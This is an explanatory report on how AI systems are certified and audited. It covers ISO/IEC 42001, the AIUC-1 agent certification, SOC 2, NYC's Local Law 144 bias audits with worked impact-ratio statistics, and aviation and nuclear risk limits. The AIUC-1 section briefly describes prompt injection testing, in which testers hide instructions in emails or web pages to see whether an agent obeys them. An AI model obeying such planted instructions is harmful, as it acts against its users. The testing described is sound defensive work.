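ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In the first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors review documents: the scope, the required policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. A serious failure to meet the standard delays the certificate until the company corrects the failure.

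The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate during the three years.

To accredit a certifier, a national accreditation body examines whether it is competent and impartial, and watches some of its audits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* mentions that BSI, a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. A firm can sell ISO certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's name.

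Certifiers of every kind of management system follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to act as consultants on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The rules on auditors' knowledge are needed because someone who has spent years auditing factories' quality manuals may not recognise a badly designed test of a language model.

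Some well-known certificates are older than these rules. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one from Schellman, an American audit firm, in January 2025. Microsoft followed that year with a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Every certificate states a scope, which buyers can easily overlook. Amazon's announcement listed Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, but not Rekognition, the company's face-recognition service. A customer who read only the headline might have assumed that the certificate covered all of Amazon's AI.

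### How a certified company can release a harmful product

Suppose a hypothetical company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its certificate covers that product. Its managers decide to accept up to 2% dangerously wrong answers. Its testers measure a rate of 1.4%, a manager signs the approval, and the company releases the chatbot. At that rate, if people ask it 200,000 questions a month, about 2,800 of its answers will be dangerously wrong.

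An auditor who follows the records will find a limit, a test, a result below the limit and an authorised signature. The auditor can ask how the managers arrived at 2% and object if they have no reasoning at all, but the standard contains no lower figure that the auditor could hold them to.

The auditor would have a stronger case if the company had never considered that parents might ask about doses for children. Those questions are foreseeable, so an impact assessment that left them out would be incomplete. Even then, auditors only check samples, so this one might spend the day on another product's assessment and miss the omission.

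When a patient is harmed, the standard requires the company to respond, look for the cause and correct it. A company that does this well may keep its certificate, because its management system is working as the standard intends. The certificate still has some value to the public because the impact assessment, like the AI Act's technical file, gives investigators a record of what the managers knew.

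### What AIUC-1 tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that an outside tester attacks the product. In a prompt injection test, the tester hides instructions in an email or web page to see whether the agent obeys them. Other tests check for invented facts, leaked data, harmful answers and unsafe use of tools. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to audit firms, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

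Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, sets out the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks once the scope is settled:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close them.
3. AIUC runs the technical tests.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says that vendors that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start because they can reuse controls that the two schemes share, particularly in governance and data security.

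An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents.

In these tests, an outsider would at least question the medicine chatbot, but whether the tests exposed its errors would depend on the scenarios and the pass mark. Zeltser also warns that in the safety and society domains, a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documentation alone. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which product to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could submit an agent that drafts replies and leave out the one that issues refunds.

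### The joint offering with SOC 2

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a long-established examination of technology suppliers. Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains that in SOC engagements, accountants evaluate controls over customer data at companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors. They then issue a report with an opinion on whether the controls are well designed and effective. Unlike AIUC-1, SOC 2 does not specifically target the ways an AI agent can go wrong.

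| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | Controls over systems and customer data | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who tests or audits | A certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC runs the technical tests, and an auditor examines the other evidence |
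| Who approves the auditor | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | State licensing boards | AIUC |
| Usual interval | Yearly surveillance, with renewal after three years | Yearly | Yearly audit, with technical tests every quarter |
| Who pays | The company under audit | The company under audit | The company under audit |

Fieldguide holds an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. Customers can learn from the ISO certificate that the company has a working routine for managing AI risks. The SOC 2 report covers how the company's controls operated over a period of months. Only AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests of the agents.

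SOC 2 reports have also had quality problems. The Journal of Accountancy describes technology vendors promising "fast and easy" reports, and Zeltser argues that such promises have threatened the reports' credibility. The AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### AIUC's several roles

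Under AIUC-1, as under the other two schemes, the audited company pays for the audit, which is a familiar conflict of interest. AIUC has further conflicts because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificate and then sells insurance for the agents it has certified. An accredited ISO certifier could not help a client build its management system and then certify it.

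Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated grades. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them careful, since they would have to pay for losses caused by a badly tested agent.

This argument is decent for the harms that a policy covers. An insurer has good reason to check whether an agent can pay out a fraudulent refund, because it may receive the claim. It has much less reason to worry about a job applicant whom an agent ranks too low, because that person will probably never find out or sue. The incentive is also weaker for certified vendors that buy no insurance from AIUC.

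The organisations behind the joint offering also promote it. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, calls it "first-of-its-kind". Desai praises it as "a promising step toward more rigorous assessments", but Desai's firm, Schellman, where Sigman also works, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor.

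The tests may still be good. A comparison of incidents at certified and uncertified vendors would be better evidence, but the offering was seven weeks old in early December 2026 and could hardly have produced one.

Buyers can look up a vendor's AIUC-1 certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. Zeltser advises asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

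### How quickly a test result ages

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly software tasks. If the trend holds, that length grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> in *t* months.

| Time since the test | Growth in task length | Where this interval applies |
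| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | AIUC-1's technical tests |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | The longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| 12 months | 10-fold | AIUC-1's full audit and ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance |
| 36 months | About 1,000-fold | Renewal of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

If the best models can complete ten-hour tasks at the time of one test, the best models would complete 18-hour tasks by the next quarterly test and 100-hour tasks after a year. The three-year figure is only an extrapolation, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. On this trend, task length would double slightly less than once between quarterly tests and more than three times between yearly ones.

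These figures measure change in ability, and risk may not change in proportion. A customer-service agent that can only look up delivery dates doesn't become ten times as dangerous when its vendor installs a model that can work ten times as long. It might become safer, if the new model makes fewer mistakes or is harder to trick. An agent can also become riskier without any change to its model, as when its owner lets it issue refunds. METR's measure also uses a 50% success rate, whereas a certificate for a payment agent depends on failures that might occur once in ten thousand transactions.

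The trend also describes new models, so an agent that its vendor never updates stays the same. But attackers can use the new models, so an old finding that the agent resisted attack may no longer hold.

The effect on a management-system certificate is less direct. An annual audit may be frequent enough to check whether managers hold their reviews, but the risk assessment itself goes out of date. The company must revise it, and the auditor may not see the revision for months.

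### Findings that lapse

Testing more often doesn't help if the product changes the day after a test. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding state its assumptions and "validity conditions" and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

Suppose an auditor tests a shop's refund agent on 1 March and finds that it resists 98% of attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund. The finding could hold only while all of these remain true:

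- The agent runs on the same version of the same model, with the same instructions.
- It can refund no more than $200 without a person's approval.
- It reads only customers' messages and the shop's own order records.
- Less than 90 days have passed since the test.

If the shop raises the limit to $2,000 on 10 April, the finding lapses that day, even though the next quarterly test isn't due until the end of May. The agent's ability hasn't changed, but a successful fraud can now cost ten times as much. AIUC-1's three-month rule already works like the last condition.

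Someone has to notice when a condition fails. The shop knows its own refund limit, but unless its contract requires notice, it may not know that its supplier has changed the model. The shop also has a reason not to report a failure, since it could lose customers if the finding lapses. The monitoring software that Brundage and colleagues recommend would solve part of this problem if it reported to the auditor or a public registry as well as to the shop.

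Choosing the conditions takes judgement too. If every edit to the agent's instructions cancels the finding, it will lapse several times a week and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. If only "major" changes cancel it, the shop and the auditor can disagree about what is major. The refund limit is a good condition because both can check the number.

Cristian Trout and Rajiv Dattani, two of the proposal's listed authors, are from AIUC, which would have more tests to run if findings expired sooner. But the argument for the proposal doesn't depend on their interest, because a test of one configuration is poor evidence about another.

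### Research on continuous assurance

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, want to replace periodic reports with a stream of evidence. They borrow the idea from cybersecurity, where many companies now monitor their defences continuously instead of relying on an occasional checklist.

The method breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and links each to a risk, a control and evidence that the control works. A claim that people oversee an agent might lead to a rule that a person must approve every refund above $200. Software could then check the transaction log for unapproved refunds above that amount. Each check passes or fails, and the results combine into a status for the claim, the system and the whole organisation. A failed check can invalidate the claim that depends on it.

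Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks for AI audit and assurance and found that the frameworks relied heavily on documents, with too little automation and continuous monitoring. Their own framework reached Level 4, "posture-ready", but on a benchmark they had designed around the same idea. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot as a worked example. This shows that official guidance can be turned into checks for a real product, but not that the checks would catch harm sooner than an annual audit would.

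Automation also favours what software can count. The refund check would pass even if an employee approved 400 refunds an hour without reading any of them. A person would have to watch the employee work, or plant fraudulent requests among the real ones, to learn whether the oversight was effective.

The method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on people. Assessors from outside the team that built or runs a system interview everyone from leaders to the people the system affects. They then score the process and the results against a rubric of good practice and write a report with recommendations. They can repeat this at several points in a system's life, including before release, when problems are cheaper to fix. The researchers call this examination of process and results "assurance" and use "audit" only for checks on a system's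 outcomes, a distinction they borrow from business accounting.

The researchers tested the method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Each trial revealed problems specific to the system, and the researchers found early evidence that the method is usable and comprehensive. By contrast, they cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

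The evidence has other limits. The research team applied its own method in both trials, so nobody yet knows whether other assessors would reach the same scores. The experts judged how useful the method seemed but did not run it themselves. Kim and colleagues found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters, and they call for larger and longer studies. Neither trial involved an agent that changes every few weeks. Interviews about such an agent could be out of date before the assessors finished writing them up.

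## New York City's annual bias audits

ISO and AIUC-1 certificates are voluntary, but New York City has made one kind of AI audit compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers there to get an outside bias audit of certain hiring software every year and publish a summary of the results.

New York City turned a principle as vague as "hire fairly" into a calculation that anyone with the figures can repeat. To do this, it had to choose one definition of fairness, which compares how often hiring software favours people of each sex and race. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and state auditors have examined the city agency that enforces the law.

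### Which employers need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the agency that enforces the law limits that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone.
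- It gives the score more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the score to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer that combines a software-generated CV score with an interview and a written test needs an audit if the CV score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally and the score never overrules the others. The software may score applicants the same way in both cases, and outsiders can't see the weights.

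An employer may not use a covered tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. But the audit stays valid for the full year even if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

The auditor must be independent. The rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

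The employer must post the summary on its website, with the date it first used the tool and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how they can ask for an alternative process or an accommodation. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost about $550,000, which would matter to a small employer but hardly to a large bank.

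### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The auditor first calculates a rate for each group. For a tool that decides who advances, this is the selection rate, the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects. For a tool that gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the sample median.

The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that did best. The result is the impact ratio:

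impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men, or 30%, and 72 of 300 women, or 24%. The impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 for women and 1 for men. The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits and found that 54% contained a ratio above 1. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some, for instance, excluded very small groups.

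### The four-fifths rule, which the city did not adopt

Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidance, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice works against a group whether or not anyone intended it. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly at this threshold. If the tool had selected 71 women instead of 72, the ratio would have been 0.79, below the threshold.

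The four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and comply fully, as long as the audit was independent, recent and public. The employer might still face a discrimination claim under other laws. A different body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination laws.

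The law specifies the measurement precisely but doesn't set a threshold for the result. A reasonable argument for this is that a hard limit of 0.80 would let chance decide the outcome for small groups, and an employer that scored 0.81 would advertise the figure as proof of fairness. Disclosure lets applicants, journalists and lawyers draw their own conclusions.

The audit results still need interpretation, and auditors and vendors have interpreted them for themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" its standards even in audits that lacked the race or sex of most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish.

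### What twenty applicants can tell an auditor

Suppose the auditor of the same tool compares racial groups. The tool again selects 120 of 400 applicants from the most-selected group, and it selects four of the 20 applicants from another group. The smaller group's selection rate is 20% and its impact ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths. Selecting one more person from that group would have raised the ratio to 0.83, and selecting two more would have raised it to 1.

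A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. It treats the applicants as a sample and gives a range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The standard method works with the logarithm of the ratio. If the tool selects *a* of *n* people in one group and *b* of *m* in the comparison group, the standard error of that logarithm is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

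For the group of 20, the standard error is √(1/4 − 1/20 + 1/120 − 1/400), or about 0.45. To get a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and takes the exponential of the result, which is about 2.4. Dividing the ratio by 2.4 gives the lower limit, and multiplying it by 2.4 gives the upper limit.

| Group, compared with 120 selected out of 400 | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval |
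| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 selected out of 300 | 0.80 | 0.62 to 1.03 |
| 4 selected out of 20 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.62 |
| 40 selected out of 200 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.91 |

The data on 20 people could come from a tool that selects the group at about a quarter of the other group's rate, or from one that strongly favours the group. With 200 people and the same rate, the interval lies entirely below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even the figure for 300 women is uncertain, because its interval ranges from a serious disadvantage to a very slight advantage.

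Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a tool selects 30% of 40,000 men and 28.5% of 30,000 women, the ratio is 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the confidence interval runs from about 0.93 to 0.97, so the gap is almost certainly real, and at the men's rate the tool would have selected 450 more women. The city requires only the ratio, but an auditor who also reported the interval would avoid both mistakes.

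The rules allow an auditor to omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing some very noisy numbers. Gerchick and colleagues found that this exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. A tool could disadvantage these groups for years without any single employer having enough applicants to detect it. Hiring, unlike rare catastrophic accidents, produces thousands of results that can be counted across employers.

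### What the calculation misses

A tool that picked applicants at random would score very well on this audit, because with enough applicants every group's impact ratio would be close to 1. The tool would still be useless to the employer and unfair to well-qualified applicants. The calculation doesn't include whether the selected people were suitable for the job, so it wouldn't reveal a tool that rejects the best candidates in every group at the same rate.

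The law also doesn't require audits to cover disability, age or pregnancy. Video interview software might mark down people with a speech impairment, and an audit that met the law's requirements would not report results for them. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on the rule-making that attributed this gap partly to industry lobbying. Auditors could have added such groups voluntarily, but nearly every published audit covered only the required ones. By contrast, vendors in the European Union will have to document foreseeable sources of discrimination more broadly once the AI Act's rules for hiring tools apply.

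For scoring tools, comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss a disparity at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. The audit summary does not have to mention this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers set different cut-offs.

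The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. In this invented example, the second employer has a ratio that anyone would question:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First employer | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Second employer | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.40 |
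| Both together | 330 of 1,100 | 312 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Both employers could post the 0.95 figure. Pooling is useful because it gives the auditor larger groups and so narrower intervals. The simplest remedy is to publish the employer's own figure, even if it is uncertain, alongside the pooled one.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom over which data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law lets them exclude particular periods if they disclose this. An auditor who wanted a good result could look for the most flattering year. The rules also largely let auditors decide what access to the tool to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

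### Inside the published audits

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city kept no public list of audits. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs.

Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. One report disappeared from its website before they saved it. Google's deleted principles raised the same difficulty, but a law required the New York documents.

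In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues (2024) found that 96% of the 386 ratios in its 13 reports were above 0.80. The two results differ mostly because the first percentage counts audits and the second counts ratios. The 13 reports had about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, about seven in ten reports would contain a low one. The tools therefore look worse when judged by the share of audits with a low ratio than by the share of ratios that are low.

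Missing data make both percentages less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s* / (*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

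In the example of 72 women selected out of 300, there might also be 100 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 72 / 400, or 18%, and their impact ratio to 0.60. If the tool selected all 100, the ratio would be 1.43. Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely because the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share dropped to 28%.

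The rules allow audits to use "test data" if an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In a few of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the impact ratios did not measure the tool's behavior.

Requiring an audit every year was not much of a safeguard either. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other 12 organisations may have broken the law, stopped using the tool, or moved the new report somewhere hard to find. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. An employer that does this renews its audit but learns nothing about how the tool currently behaves.

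Some reports from different employers also had many identical results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to draw on the same underlying analysis. Pooled data from several employers might innocently explain the overlap, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. A job applicant reading JetBlue's page could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

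People who sell these audits have also criticised the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to produce the audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists the range of groups and the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

### Why an employer's silence is hard to interpret

Student investigators in Wright and colleagues' study searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and the notices that candidates should receive, and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices. In an early news report, *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found public results from only five companies after the law took effect, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies had applicant-tracking software, according to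 an industry report.

Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance" rather than conclude that almost every employer was breaking the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software meets the three-part definition. If it decides that the software doesn't, it has to publish nothing, not even that decision. Applicant-tracking software may also do no more than store CVs.

A researcher who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell from the website alone whether the employer is in breach of the law. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, or might use one but give its score no more weight than the interview. It might have posted an audit where applicants wouldn't think to look. It might also have stopped using the software to avoid the law. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that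 some employers had done so by September 2024.

The missing audits also make the published ones harder to interpret. An employer whose draft audit shows a ratio of 0.50 has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool, since publishing the figure could help someone sue. If many employers have reasoned this way, the public sees mainly the better results.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they use a covered tool. A registry would make audits easier to find, but it would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. The city could instead require every large employer to file a short signed statement that it uses a covered tool, uses software it considers exempt, or uses neither. Employers that claim an exemption would have to explain why. Failing to file would be a breach, and anyone could see which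 employers had not filed.

### The Comptroller's check on the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced the near-identical HireVue reports, so stricter enforcement would probably bring the firm work. DLA Piper's separate account gives the same main figures.

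Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had already located bias audits for 32 companies. The city's agency reviewed those companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, which was available to help. Vague rules may explain some of the difference, but these omissions suggest the agency mostly failed to apply the standards it had.

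One employer could account for several of the 17 potential violations, and the Comptroller's findings are not court rulings. But the count could miss the worst breaches, because all 32 companies had published something and nobody reviewed a similar sample of employers that had published nothing.

The Comptroller's staff also posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was advised to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

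This undermines evidence that the agency had relied on. Its head at the time told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A low count doesn't show that there are few problems if the hotline loses most complaints. Rejected applicants also rarely have grounds for a complaint, because they don't know how the software scored them or anyone else.

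Mayuga also gave a fair explanation for the weak enforcement. The agency mainly handles consumer and workplace matters and is "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The city gave it a new, undefined kind of audit to enforce but no new resources.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year. Investigators would also interview staff and ask for demonstrations of tools.

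However, Timko and Schmidt report that the agency declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because a better hotline will not help much when people can hardly see the violations that affect them.

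### Enforcement and legislation in 2026

Since the audit, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client warning from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency now has a research and analytics division and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The firm advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use.

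More staff and technical skill would address the problem Mayuga described. But no prominent case under Local Law 144 had emerged by early December 2026, and Levine's best-known initiatives concern prices and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare and that the agency had not followed up on them. Until the agency publicly fines an employer for a missing or inadequate audit, other employers have little reason to change what they do.

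The law's main duties seem unchanged since 2023. The council passed a related measure, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool without tightening it and gives private employers no new duties.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different choices other states have made. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, and has required them to disclose their use of AI to employees. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a detailed notice to applicants and employees but no bias audit. Its courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, so employers will have a reason to test their tools,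 but they can keep bad results private.

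## Numerical risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

New York City makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no minimum for them. Aviation and nuclear regulators have for decades set numerical limits on much worse outcomes. The best-known figures are one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours, and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

Engineers estimate rates this low from the failure rates of parts, the design of backup systems, and models of how accidents unfold, because nobody can confirm them by waiting for accidents. Some AI researchers want developers to adopt similar limits, but much of the evidence used to estimate an aircraft's failure rate has no equivalent for an AI model.

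### One in a billion per flight hour

US regulations require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". Inspectors could disagree about what that means, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attaches numbers to it and to three milder categories in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
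| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10<sup>−7</sup>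 / 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

The limit comes from an accident record and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once.

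An aircraft design must do more than meet the numerical limit. The FAA won't accept a calculation that a failure is extremely improbable if experience suggests that it can happen. With narrow exceptions, the design must also prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### How a manufacturer argues for the number

A manufacturer first lists the ways the aircraft's functions could fail and how severe each failure would be. For a catastrophic failure, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces it back to combinations of smaller failures, and estimate the rate of each smaller failure.

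The FAA gives an example with two failures. In one, a part has failed without anyone noticing, but inspections are frequent enough that the chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000. The other failure happens once per million flight hours. The aircraft is lost only if both occur, so the engineers multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Because the same component may fly on thousands of aircraft, a manufacturer can estimate both factors from tests and service records without having to observe a billion hours of flight.

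The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Two hydraulic pumps that share a power supply can stop together, and a fragment from a burst pressure vessel can cut both sets of pipes if they run close to each other. The FAA treats such failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the ban on catastrophic single failures applies.

The FAA doesn't quantify every risk. It considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to calculate. For complex electronics and software, where engineers can't test every state, it accepts "development assurance". This is a documented process in which engineers define what the system must do, check that the requirements are complete, and verify that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

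A trained AI model is more like the software than the pumps, because it doesn't wear out. But development assurance is also hard to apply to it, because its developers don't write a requirement for each behaviour and can't yet work out most of its behaviour from its weights.

### Reactor benchmarks and an undefined release

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two health objectives to limit harm to the public. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of dying from cancer.

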